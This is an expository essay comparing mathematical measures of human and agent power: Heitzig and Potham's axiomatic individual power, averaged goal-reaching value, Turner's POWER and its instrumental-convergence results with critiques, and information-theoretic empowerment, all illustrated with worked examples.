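| Four-way spinner, no choice | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0 bits | −2 bits |

Two certain goals score 1 bit for any ζ, because 1 to any power is 1. Four goals with probability 0.5 each also score 1 bit at ζ = 1, where the sum is 4 × 0.5 = 2, but they score 0 bits at ζ = 2, where the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Heitzig and Potham think that the person with two certain outcomes has more power, and they include I5 so that the measure ranks that person higher. I5 reverses a familiar principle from the study of inequality, which favours transfers from the rich to the poor.

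When ζ = 2 and there is no discounting, C² is the chance that a person would attain the goal in both of two independent attempts. The sum then credits each goal according to how far the person could rely on attaining it. This is sensible for a measure of power because people make plans with several stages, and a plan fails if any stage fails.

But the last two rows of the table count against it. A person whose room depends on a spinner has no choice, and neither does a person who must go to one particular room. If Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom extends to chance outcomes, the two should tie. They tie only at ζ = 1, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. At ζ = 2, the person at the spinner ranks below the person with one certain room, and someone who can choose between two different coin tosses ranks no higher than the person with one certain room. I5 makes the formula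 measure predictability as well as choice, and one can value predictability without thinking that it is a kind of power.

The case for ζ = 2 in particular is weaker than the case for some ζ above 1. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 mainly from symmetry. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs scores log₂ k. If all k are equally likely whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) · log₂ k, and one might say that nature has all the power instead. With ζ = 2 the two scores are equally far from zero. But in this argument, as in the table, the starting state belongs to no goal, which breaks their own rule that every state belongs to some goal. Under that rule the sum is always at least 1, and no score is negative.

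The preference for certain outcomes over coin tosses also depends on the pragmatic choice in the definition of capability. The six axioms also allow C = γ · √E[C′²], which gives a goal with a probability of 0.5 a capability of about 0.71 before discounting. At ζ = 2, the squared capabilities of four such goals sum to 4 × 0.5 = 2, so they score 1 bit, the same as two certain goals. I5 applies to capabilities, so it favours reliable outcomes only if capability is an ordinary probability or something close to it.

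The exponent ζ still has an effect in a world without chance, where reliability is not an issue. A goal at distance d contributes (γ^d)^ζ, the same as it would at ζ = 1 with a discount factor of γ^ζ, so a modeller who raises ζ to penalise risk also penalises distance more heavily. For example, at γ = 0.8 and ζ = 1, the one-way corridor with six more places in single file ranks above the landing with its three cupboards, by 3.95 to 3.4. Raising ζ to 2 is equivalent to lowering the discount factor to 0.64, and the landing then ranks higher, by 2.92 to 2.66.

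In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) allow any ζ of 1 or more. They note that a small ζ favours a person with many moderate capabilities, while a large ζ favours a person with a few strong ones.

### A sum or an average

Set ζ to 1, let every state be a goal, and assume that the person pursues each goal by the best policy. Each capability is then the first-arrival value, and

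I(s) = log₂(N × averaged goal-reaching value)

In the flat, the hall's average of 0.925 becomes a sum of 3.7 and a power of 1.89 bits. The kitchen and the study have 1.82 bits each, and the street has 0. The ranking doesn't change, since N is the same for every place. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write power for any ζ as log₂ N plus the logarithm of the average of C^ζ.

The sum and the average can respond differently when the list of goals changes. Suppose the modeller adds the four rooms of a neighbour's flat, to which the person has no key. From the hall the sum is still 3.7, since each new goal contributes 0, but the average falls by half to 3.7/8, or 0.4625. The average therefore violates I4, because adding rooms to the map lowers it even though the person can do everything they could do before.

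An average can also mislead in the other direction for the same reason. If a government closes half of the places on a list, the average correctly falls. If it then removes the closed places from the list, the average recovers, although nobody can go anywhere new. The sum falls when the places close and doesn't change when they are removed from the list.

Some measures of freedom deliberately use a share. Barberà and colleagues describe the philosopher Hillel Steiner's proposal to divide the number of actions a person is free to take by the total number on a given list, which includes actions the person is not free to take. A share makes sense when the list has a meaning of its own. In Krakovna and colleagues' work on future tasks, the goals are the tasks an agent might receive next, and the average is its expected discounted success at the next one. If many of those tasks are impossible,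 the agent should expect to do badly. When the question is how much a person could bring about, the list is usually only a modelling decision, so the sum is better.

However, the sum still depends on how the modeller lists the goals. Unreachable goals add nothing to it, but splitting a reachable goal in two increases it.

### How people would really pursue their goals

Optimal value counts the combination safe as easy to open even for someone who doesn't know the combination. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by computing capability from a model of what people would do if they had the goal. They list several reasons why a person might fall short of the best policy: they may lack information, carry out an action badly, have to explore, depend on what others do, or be unable to work out a good plan. (One could modify POWER, the average over reward functions, in the same way.)

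In their example of such a model, a person acts from habit with some probability, following a default policy that reflects social norms. Otherwise the person chooses deliberately but imperfectly, picking better actions more often than worse ones. A rationality parameter β determines how much more often. The choice also depends on what the person believes other people will do, and these beliefs may be false.

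Suppose a machine has k buttons, each of which gives a different product, and a customer is e^β times as likely to press the button they want as any particular other one. Their chance of getting what they want is e^β/(e^β + k − 1). Adding buttons makes more goals available but also makes mistakes more likely, and Heitzig and Potham show that power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). If e^β = 10 and ζ = 2, the best number of buttons is nine.

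| Number of buttons | Chance of the right one | Power of this customer | Power of one who never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.56 | 1.47 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.52 bits | 5.64 bits |

Optimal value would be higher for the machine with fifty buttons, and would keep rising as more buttons were added. There is a best number of buttons only because ζ is above 1. At ζ = 1 the same customer has 2.32 bits with nine buttons and 3.08 with fifty, and the figure keeps rising with more. The conclusion that a menu can be too long therefore depends on both imperfect people and a preference for reliability.

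Using a behavioural model also captures gains that optimal value misses. Learning the safe's combination makes a person much more likely to open it, even though the best policy for opening it stays the same. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect a system guided by their measure to teach people useful skills and give them information, though this is an intuition they have not proved.

The drawback of individual power is that a situation no longer has a score of its own. The optimal goal-reaching value of the hall depends on the doors, the discount and the list of goals, but individual power there also depends on who is standing in the hall and what the modeller believes about them. If one person scores lower than another, the cause may be a locked door, a lack of skill or a pessimistic model. Habits and norms make the cause even harder to identify, because someone who would not enter a neighbour's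 unlocked flat, even if they had a reason to, has the same capability of getting in as someone who finds the door locked.

The model may also be wrong, and its errors directly affect the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that results about the modelled person apply to the real person only to the extent that the model is accurate. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn of "wishful thinking", in which a system forms convenient but inaccurate models of the world, especially of human behaviour. For example, a system that assumes customers never press the wrong button will give them a score of 5.64 bits when the correct score is 0.52.

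The model in the 2025 version was not meant to be fully realistic. It assumes that people plan as if the AI system will take the worst action it has not promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham say they made this assumption to give the system a reason to make promises. To calculate how often people succeed, they use a separate estimate of what the system will really do. The assumption may be useful in designing a system, but it makes the measure less credible as a description of how much power people have.

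Optimal value is probably the better choice for comparing places, because it doesn't depend on the person's competence. Judging how much particular people can do is hard without a behavioural model, and the score is then only as reliable as the evidence for that model.

### Which axioms a critic could reject

Some of the axioms can be dropped without much damage to the idea of counting. Without I7, any increasing function could replace the logarithm, and states would still rank in the same order. Dropping I6 alone changes nothing, because I7, with the product rule that its proof assumes, also forces f to be a power of C. If both are dropped, f can be any function that rises from 0 and curves upwards, and a delay can change a ranking. Without I5, ζ can take any value above 0, including 1. Without I4, an average can replace the sum. With no discounting, the logarithm of the averaged goal-reaching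 value satisfies every axiom except I4 and I5. A critic who thinks that a share of goals is the right quantity, and that reliability is a separate matter, is therefore led to the averaged value.

Giving up I3 changes more, because independence makes power a sum over goals. Pattanaik and Xu had doubts about their own version of the axiom. Without I3, a goal's contribution may depend on which others the person can attain, and the remaining axioms barely constrain how. Losing the sum would also be a practical problem, because Heitzig and Potham hope to estimate it from a random sample of goals when there are too many to go through.

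The most serious dispute is about neutrality. Barberà and colleagues quote an example by the economist Amartya Sen, in which a person wants to walk home. In one case they may only hop home on one leg, and in the other they may only walk. Each case has one option, so counting implies that the person is equally free in both, which Sen finds absurd.

Jones and Sugden suggested two rules that conflict with the axiom of indifference between no-choice situations. Adding an option increases freedom if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything already on the menu, and otherwise makes no difference. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Then adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, while adding hopping to {walk} makes no difference, so {walk} must rank above {hop}. The axiom ranks them equally, so anyone who finds both rules convincing must reject it.

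Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, replies that such puzzles come from confusing freedom with freedom of choice. An agent can have freedom without freedom of choice, and can gain one without gaining the other. On this view, the person who may only walk is free to walk but has no choice about how to get home. Heitzig and Potham's formula happens to reflect both facts, since a single certain goal gives a sum of 1 and a power of 0 bits. But this does not answer Sen, because a person who may only hop gets the same two numbers.

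A critic who agrees with Sen can weight the options. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, shows that ranking menus by the sum of their options' positive weights satisfies strict monotonicity and independence, whatever the weights are. If people disagree about the weights, every set of positive weights ranks two menus the same way only when one menu contains everything on the other.

The corresponding formula for goals is log₂ Σ_g w(g) · C(s, g)^ζ, where w(g) is the weight of goal g. Disagreement about the weights is an even bigger problem here. One state ranks at least as high as another under all weights only if every goal is at least as attainable from the first. If every state is a goal, this never happens, because each state is the best place from which to reach itself. For example, a person locked out of their flat is better placed to reach the street than a person inside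 it, so without neutrality or some other way to fix the weights, we can't say that the person locked out has less power.

Some critics would give weight only to what the person really wants. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) requires that a measure of power not depend on a probability distribution over reward functions, because a human has one utility function. Heitzig and Potham's sum contains no such distribution, but it weights all goals equally, which has much the same effect as a uniform distribution. They defend this approach on the grounds that people's goals change, behaviour does not reveal those goals uniquely, and predictions of them are always uncertain.

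Some approaches fall between weighting all goals equally and counting only one. *Notes on Effective Freedom* ranks one menu above another if, for every preference ordering in some collection, the first menu contains an option that beats everything on the second. Depending on the collection, this ranking can coincide with Pattanaik and Xu's count or with a ranking by the best option alone. Heitzig and Potham suggest something similar for goals, where an AI system could start out ignorant of what a person wants, learn from experience, and replace the plain sum with an expected value under its current beliefs. If the system learned nothing, it would keep treating all goals alike. If it became certain of one goal, the person's power would depend only on their chance of attaining that goal.

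## The case for averaging optimal value over many rewards

Most people want several things, some more than others. A reward function represents such preferences better than a list of goals that are either attained or not, because it can give every state its own number. The optimal value of a state then measures how well someone with those preferences could do from there. Averaging optimal value over many reward functions measures how well someone could do on average from that state when their preferences are unknown.

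### From average value to POWER

Let R be a reward function drawn from a reward prior, and let V\*_R(s) be the optimal value of state s for that function. Turner and colleagues define

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E_R[V\*_R(s) − R(s)]

where E_R is the average over the prior. As with goals, the maximum sits inside the average, so the agent can follow a different policy for each reward function.

The formula corrects the plain average of V\*_R(s) in two ways. First, Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can do nothing about it. If palaces have a high average reward, a prisoner in a palace should not score higher just for being there. Second, they correct for scale. The weights on all rewards, including the current one, add up to 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the average value usually grows with it. Without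 the current reward, the remaining weights γ + γ² + … add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore the best weighted average of future rewards that the agent can expect, and it has a limit at γ = 1.

Counting goals under the per-step convention is a special case. Suppose the prior puts probability 1/N on each of the N indicator rewards. The expected optimal value is then

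E_R[V\*_R(s)] = (1/N) · Σ_g V_step(s, g)

which is the per-step averaged goal-reaching value. R(s) is 1 for one goal in N, so POWER subtracts 1/N from this average and rescales it. In the flat at γ = 0.9, the hall's per-step average of 9.25 becomes (0.1/0.9) × (9.25 − 0.25) = 1. The kitchen and the study have 0.95 and the street has 0.25. The order is the same as before, because the correction subtracts the same amount everywhere. The hall's score of 1 is the highest possible. Turner and colleagues proved that POWER can't exceed the expected reward of the best state in the environment, and that a state attains this maximum if the agent can get from it to any state in one step and stay there.

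The first-arrival average is also a special case if the agent can stay in every state. Otherwise it isn't, because a reward that depends only on the current state can't distinguish a first visit from a later one.

### What an extra option is worth

Suppose an agent is one step away from each of n absorbing states and can't stay where it is. Whatever the reward function, it should go to the one with the highest reward. If the states' rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the agent's POWER is the expected maximum of n draws, at any discount rate.

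If an agent can choose among n states whose rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that all n rewards fall below x is xⁿ, and the expected maximum is n/(n + 1). *Seeking Power Is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), a post on Turner's website turntrout, gives the example of an agent choosing between candy, chocolate and a hug, so n is 3 and its POWER is 3/4. For exponential rewards with a mean of 1, the lowest of n draws averages 1/n, the gap to the next averages 1/(n − 1), and so on up to the highest, so the expected maximum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58. If each reward is independently 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, the expected maximum is the chance that at least one reward is 1, or 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The indicator prior gives a reward of 1 to a single state chosen at random from all N states, and the agent can get it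 with probability n/N.

| Reward prior | POWER with n options | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | n/(n + 1) | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 1.50 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| 1 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | 1 − 0.99ⁿ | 0.020 | 0.096 | 0.634 |
| Indicator, N = 1,000 | n/N | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

The rows use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row. A hundred options are worth 1.5 times as much as two under the uniform prior, 3.5 times under the exponential, 32 times under the rare rewards and 50 times under the indicator prior. An extra option helps only when it beats all the others, which rarely happens if the agent already has a hundred uniform draws to choose from. Under the indicator prior only one state is good, so a new option never duplicates another good one and always adds 1/N. The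 value under the rare rewards is also roughly proportional to the number of options when np is small, because 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is then close to np.

Counting therefore suits a world where good outcomes are rare and an agent can seldom choose between two of them. With an exponential prior, average optimal value is roughly the logarithm of the count. Heitzig and Potham's individual power also gives the logarithm of the count when the goals can be reached with certainty. Exponential rewards fall outside Turner and colleagues' definition, which requires a bounded prior to guarantee that the average exists, but the average still exists for these rewards if there are finitely many states.

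Under all four priors, having more absorbing states is better, but the priors can give different rankings when the extra options take longer to reach. The turntrout post describes two flatmates who agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. The first has more power when γ is near 0, and the second when γ is near 1. In between, the answer depends on the prior. Suppose one landing leads directly to two rooms, and another leads to a passage with three rooms. A person can stay in any of the rooms for good, but can't stay on a landing or in the passage. Under uniform rewards, the first landing's POWER is 2/3 and the second's is ½(1 − γ) + ¾γ, so the second is better only if γ is above 2/3. Under the indicator prior, their scores are 2/N and (1 + 2γ)/N, so the second is better if γ is above ½, and the two priors give opposite rankings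 at γ = 0.6.

### The hall and the pit again

In the house with three rooms and a trapdoor, a person can stay put only in the pit. As γ nears 1, only the long run matters. A person in the hall can either drop into the pit for good or walk back and forth between the hall and the best room, earning the average of their rewards, x. If the pit's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, the larger of x and the pit's reward has an expected value of (1 + x²)/2 for a given x. The expected value of x² is 0.421, so the hall's POWER is 0.710. The rooms have the same POWER because a person in a room can always return to the hall. The pit's POWER is 0.5.

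The pit looks much better here than it did in the count. Under the indicator prior, the corresponding limits are 0.6 for the hall and the rooms and 0.2 for the pit. The pit's 0.5 under uniform rewards is the average reward of a single place, and a person who is stuck there gets that much by luck. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved that this is the lowest score any state can have when rewards are independent and identically distributed, and that the highest is the expected maximum of N draws, which is 0.833 for five places. A POWER of 0.710 is thus about 63 per cent of the way up the available range. (Turner also conjectured tighter lower bounds, based on reachable states and on empowerment.)

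Turner also proved that POWER at γ = 1 is the same everywhere if every state can reach every other. At lower values of γ, if two states can each reach the other for certain in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. So at γ = 0.9, if a step is certain to lead to a particular state and lowers POWER by more than 0.1, no single step is certain to undo it. Much the same is true of the averaged goal-reaching value.

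### Choice without a taste for certainty

The floor on POWER also solves a problem with how individual power treats chance. In individual power, no exponent ζ can both give the four-way spinner the same score as one certain room and rank a choice between two certain rooms above a choice between two coin tosses.

Uniform rewards do both. If people stay for good in whichever room they reach, the person with one certain room and the person at the spinner both have a POWER of 0.5. Someone choosing between two certain rooms has 0.667, and someone choosing between the two coin tosses has 0.617. The coin tosses rank lower, without any axiom favouring reliability, because each is an average of two rewards. Averages differ less from each other than single rewards do, so there is less to gain from choosing. The one-way ring, where a person passes through five rooms without making any choices, also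 scores the minimum of 0.5.

The indicator prior gives the pair of certain rooms and the pair of coin tosses the same value, 2/N, so the advantage comes from allowing several states to be good at once.

### Two good things at once

A more serious weakness of indicator goals is that each covers only one state, so they can't show whether an agent could have two good things together or would have to give up one to get the other.

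Suppose two restaurants each serve soup or salad, followed by fish or steak. The first sells two set menus, soup with fish and salad with steak. The second lets diners combine the courses as they like. In both, the starters are one step away, the main courses are two steps away, and diners then leave by the same door. The two restaurants therefore have the same discounted count at any discount. But a diner who wants soup and steak can have both only in the second. Turner and colleagues devised a similar fork as an objection to empowerment, and the objection applies equally to counting.

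With uniform rewards and no discounting, a diner in the second restaurant picks the better of two dishes at each course, for an expected total of 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.333. A diner in the first restaurant picks the better of two set menus. Each menu has an expected total of 1, and the expected gap between them is 7/15, so the better one has an expected total of 1 + 7/30, or about 1.233. The second restaurant offers every meal that the first does and two more, so a diner can do at least as well there under any reward function.

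How much this matters depends on how common good dishes are. If each dish is worth 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the second restaurant's advantage is 2p²(1 − p)². At p = ½ the advantage is 0.125, with a total of 1.5 for the second restaurant and 1.375 for the first. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.0002 on a total of 0.04, because two dishes are rarely both good. Someone who thinks that people usually care about one thing at a time can reasonably ignore the difference.

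A defender of counting could make each state record the whole meal so far, which gives two complete meals in the first restaurant and four in the second. This works, but the answer then depends on how the modeller describes the states. POWER has a milder form of the same limitation because it adds up rewards for separate states, so it can't represent a diner who likes fish only after soup unless the states record the starter. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, raises this as a general limit of results based on discounted rewards, and works with preferences over final outcomes instead.

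### Turning a reward function into a goal

The weakness is the choice of goals, because a goal can represent any reward function if the modeller changes the environment to suit. The ICLR blog post's construction turns rewards into chances of ending in a success state, and a policy's overall chance of success is then exactly 1 − γ times its expected discounted reward.

Suppose the diner values soup and steak at 1 each and the other dishes at 0, with γ = 0.9. If dishes can be combined, the best chance of success is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 0.171. With only set menus, the diner takes the soup and the fish and has a chance of 0.09. The single goal of reaching the success state now distinguishes the two restaurants.

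If rewards lie between 0 and 1, multiplying the expected optimal value over any prior by 1 − γ gives an average chance of reaching a goal, with a different success state for each reward function. Reaching success should not be discounted again, because a second discount is equivalent to lowering γ in the original problem, which can change the best policy.

The conversion is less useful for computing values. In the post's experiment on Cliff Walking, an agent must reach a target on a grid of 48 squares without stepping off a cliff. Ordinary Q-learning on the original problem soon reached a success rate of 100 per cent, while four goal-reaching methods applied to the converted problem struggled to match it. The conversion replaces a steady supply of rewards with rare random endings, so each attempt provides less information. In another test, where an agent has to swim up a river, goal-reaching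 Q-learning matched or beat ordinary Q-learning only when the river was long.

### Between one goal and many

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, describes a family of priors that ranges from the indicator prior to the dense priors, which give every state its own reward. The paper concerns agents that train without any reward, then receive a reward function and must act well on it at once. Researchers usually judge such agents by their average performance over many tasks, and Ollivier trains them on that average directly. With unlimited computing power, the best solution would be to compute the optimal policy for every reward function in advance, and the agent's score would then be the average optimal value. Real agents have to treat some reward functions alike, and most of the paper is about which ones.

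The "scattered" prior in Ollivier's family picks k states at random and gives each a random weight. With k = 1, the task is to reach a single goal. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution and divided by √k, then as k grows the prior approaches white noise, in which every state has its own independent normal reward. Suppose there are finitely many states, all equally common in the data, and the agent picks one to stay in forever. Under white noise, the expected maximum reward from a choice of 2, 10 or 100 states is proportional to 0.56, 1.54 and 2.51, so the benefit of each extra option falls quickly here too. A modeller unsure how many things people care about could choose k accordingly or mix several priors. Ollivier favours mixtures because nobody knows which tasks will come up, and warns that dense normal priors on their own can lead an agent to learn a very narrow set of features.

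Ollivier's version of the goal-reaching prior also has a useful side effect. It draws a goal g with probability ρ(g), its frequency in the training data, and pays 1/ρ(g) for being there. The purpose is to keep values from vanishing in continuous spaces, where the chance of hitting an exact point is usually zero. In a finite environment, the expected optimal value is then

Σ_g ρ(g) · (1/ρ(g)) · V_step(s, g) = Σ_g V_step(s, g)

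The frequencies cancel, leaving the plain sum over goals. A rare goal counts as much as a common one, and adding unreachable states to the list with some small frequency doesn't lower the total. This property made the sum preferable to the average as a measure of how much a person could bring about.

A dense prior covers infinitely many reward functions, which can't be evaluated one by one, but a sample of them is enough to estimate a state's POWER. By Turner's error bound, if rewards are between 0 and 1, about 740 sampled functions give an estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence, however many states there are. Computing the optimal value for each sample may still be slow in a large environment.

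### What holds for most priors

Any ranking by POWER depends on the prior. If the prior puts all its probability on the indicator reward for the street, the street has the highest possible POWER, and nobody outside has more POWER than a person who is locked out. Turner and colleagues looked for comparisons that hold for most priors.

Each policy from a given state can be described by a list of how much discounted time the agent spends in each place. These lists are the agent's options. An option can be left out if no reward function makes it the only best choice. For example, if a person can stay in either of two rooms, alternating between them is never better than staying in the better one. Suppose that, after swapping the names of some pairs of places, every remaining list for state B is also a list for state A. Then A's options contain a copy of B's remaining options, and Turner and colleagues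 proved that A has at least as much POWER as B for most priors, at every discount rate.

"Most" here means that, among all the versions of a bounded prior that assign the same rewards to the states in a different order, at least as many favour A as favour B. This holds for any bounded prior. The proof pairs each version that favours B with a different version that favours A, obtained by swapping the rewards in the same way as the names. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, reordering them doesn't change the prior, so A has at least as much POWER under that prior.

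A sealed room has a POWER of 0.5 under uniform rewards. If the room instead has a door to a second room so full of smoke that anyone who enters must come straight back, the first room's options include a copy of the sealed room's, and its POWER is 0.588 at γ = 0.9. If the smoke clears and a person can stay in either room, the first room's POWER rises to 0.667.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to using such results to infer what an agent is likely to want. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values gives a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't show the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts greatly increases the number of orderings in which a crime comes first, without making the person any more likely to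 commit one. Turner and colleagues themselves note that some orderings may be more likely than others in practice.

The objection is a good reason not to treat "most orderings" as a forecast. It is weaker against POWER as a measure of what someone could do, which deliberately favours no goal. Thorstad has another example that affects both uses. A modeller replaces one shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones, which makes shutdown appear to offer many options.

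Tarsney reaches a similar result without using rewards at separate times. Tarsney treats an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. The agent's preferences are drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and never makes the agent indifferent between all of them.

- If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.
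- If all the lotteries in the smaller set lie strictly inside the larger set, so that the agent can improve on each of them in every direction, it almost certainly chooses the larger.
- If the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger, but need not be more likely.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of this kind can cover every pair of situations. POWER ranks every pair because it assigns each state a number. But when neither state's options contain a copy of the other's, as with the two rooms now and the three rooms later, the order may depend on the prior, so reports of the result should give both the prior and the discount.

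### When most goals favour less POWER

Turner and colleagues proved that, for an agent with an unknown goal, moving towards lower POWER is sometimes more likely to be optimal. In their example environment, one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal for a third of reward functions, while another leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for the other two-thirds.

Three rooms in a row give the same figures. A porch has one door to room A and another to room B. One-way doors lead from A to B and from B to C, and a person can stay in any room. Rewards are uniform and γ is close to 1. A's POWER is 3/4 because a person there can settle in the best of three rooms, and B's is 2/3 because a person there can settle in the better of two. But a person on the porch should enter A only if A is the best room, since going through A delays reaching B or C.

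An option can have a higher average value without being better for most people. Entering A delays people who prefer B or C by one step, but if people who prefer A enter B, they can never reach their best room. Fewer people suffer this second loss, but it is larger and pulls B's average down. POWER is the right measure to use when someone has to choose a door before learning which room they will like, but someone who already knows should usually ignore it.

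Extra options can also raise the average without changing which action anyone prefers. In an example of Tarsney's, going up gives three outcomes with probabilities ½, ⅓ and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities ⅓, ½ and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, ⅔ and 1/6. The first is the up lottery with the probabilities of the first two outcomes swapped, and the second is an extra option. Anyone who prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and anyone with the opposite preference goes down, with or without the extra lottery. If utilities are uniformly distributed, the average best utility is 0.5 for going up and 0.528 for going down, even though each direction is best for half of all preferences.

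Another counterexample in the turntrout post depends on the shape of the prior. One path leads to a glade where the agent stays forever, and the other leads past an oasis and a rock to a choice between mountains and a house. Most rewards are near 1, with a tail of lower ones. The average reward over several places therefore tends towards the mean, which is below the typical reward of a single place, so the glade has a slight edge although it leaves the agent no choices. According to the post, about 91 per cent of reward functions favour the glade at γ = 0.12, but the post's formula gives about 51 per cent. This is still a majority, but a much weaker example than the rooms in a row.

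### Options an agent doesn't know how to take

POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every reward function. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so POWER counts a person who can choose any one ticket as able to win at will. Turner and colleagues raise this objection themselves. The same problem arises with a safe whose combination nobody in the room knows.

Their example has an astronomical number of actions. From the start, half of them lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand one. From the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another, so an agent that tries actions at random soon learns to reach both. From the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. Under uniform rewards, the right-hand state has the higher POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, because three final states are reachable from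 it. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find two of those three, so it has only one usable option there, compared with two from the left-hand state.

Turner and colleagues respond by replacing the optimal policy with the one the agent would actually follow. They write pol(R, γ) for the best policy the agent knows for reward function R, and average the value of that policy over the prior. The result, suboptimal POWER, equals ordinary POWER when the agent always knows an optimal policy.

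At the start of the example, with γ close to 1, an agent that knows nothing acts at random and has a suboptimal POWER of ½. Once it can reach the three easy final states, its suboptimal POWER is ¾, the expected maximum of three draws. Learning about the two hidden actions as well would raise this to 5/6. The agent with three known final states should go left to keep more usable options, while the fully informed agent should go right.

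This reply answers the objection, but it has the same drawback as Heitzig and Potham's model of human behaviour. Suboptimal POWER needs an estimate of what the agent would do under every reward function in the prior, including the many that it will never have. One could in principle get this estimate for a learning program by running it on a sample of those reward functions, but for a person one would have to guess how they would pursue preferences they don't hold.

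## The case for measuring information

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of actions affects where the agent ends up. Its unit is the bit, and its mathematics comes from information theory. Because it doesn't involve preferences, it doesn't require a guess about what people would do with preferences they don't hold.

### Choices as signals

Suppose a person in a dark hall heads for either the kitchen or the study, and one time in ten goes through the wrong door. A friend then finds them in one of the rooms and tries to work out which room they meant to enter. Entropy measures the friend's uncertainty:

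H(X) = −Σ_x p(x) · log₂ p(x)

Entropy is 0 when one possibility is certain and log₂ K bits when K possibilities are equally likely. If the person is equally likely to choose either room, the friend starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. On finding the person in the kitchen, the friend can be 90 per cent sure that they meant to go there. The entropy of a 90–10 split is 0.469 bits, so the friend has learned 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

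This reduction, averaged over what the friend might find, is the mutual information between the choice A and the resulting state S:

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(A | S) is the average uncertainty about the choice that remains after seeing the state. The differences H(A) − H(A | S) and H(S) − H(S | A) are always equal, so the state carries as much information about the choice as the choice carries about the state.

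Mutual information depends on how often the person makes each choice. If they choose the kitchen four times in five, it drops to 0.358 bits. If they always choose the kitchen, it is 0, because the friend already knows the answer. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any mix of choices can produce. Here an even mix produces the highest value, 0.531 bits. The capacity would be 1 bit in good light, and 0 if both choices led to each room half the time. A person who went wrong nine times in ten would also have a capacity of 0.531 bits, since they could aim for the room they didn't want.

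### Empowerment over n steps

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's actions as a signal and its later sensor readings as the message that arrives. The n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the sensor reading after the last one. For an agent that sees which state it is in, this is

E_n(s) = max I(A₁, …, A_n; S_n | S₀ = s)

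where the maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. The agent picks the whole sequence before it starts and doesn't adjust it on the way.

In a deterministic world, E_n(s) = log₂ K, where K is the number of different states the agent can reach from s in exactly n steps. The action sequence determines the final state, so H(S_n | A₁, …, A_n) is 0 and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state. That entropy is at most log₂ K. The agent can attain this maximum by picking one sequence for each of the K states and choosing among those sequences with equal probability.

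In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculate an agent's empowerment on an infinite square grid, where it can move in four directions or stay put. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which is 5 after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. The agent has 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five actions, but many end in the same cell, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits. An agent with a hundred actions that all have the same result has zero empowerment.

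### Control without goals

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open and without imagining their lives with and without one. Salge and colleagues think such judgements reflect a preference for being prepared, and propose empowerment as a measure of preparedness. Klyubin and colleagues argue from the examples of sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee, money for a person, and the number of available moves for an Othello player. Each of these lets its owner do more but suits only one kind of agent, whereas empowerment applies the same formula to all of these agents.

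Empowerment doesn't require a list of goals or a reward prior. The calculation is also local, because n-step empowerment depends only on what can happen in the next n steps. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that ten-step empowerment was roughly highest where the average distance to all the other cells was lowest. But the measure isn't neutral in every respect. It treats all distinguishable states alike, so the modeller's description of the states partly determines which outcomes count, as a list of goals would.

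Empowerment also doesn't count outcomes the agent can't influence. A person whose room is chosen by a four-way spinner has 0 bits of empowerment, the same as a person who must go to one particular room. A choice between two certain rooms gives 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses also gives 1 bit if they lead to pairs with no room in common, because the final room shows which coin toss the person chose. If the pairs share one room, empowerment is 0.5 bits, and if the pairs are identical, it is 0.

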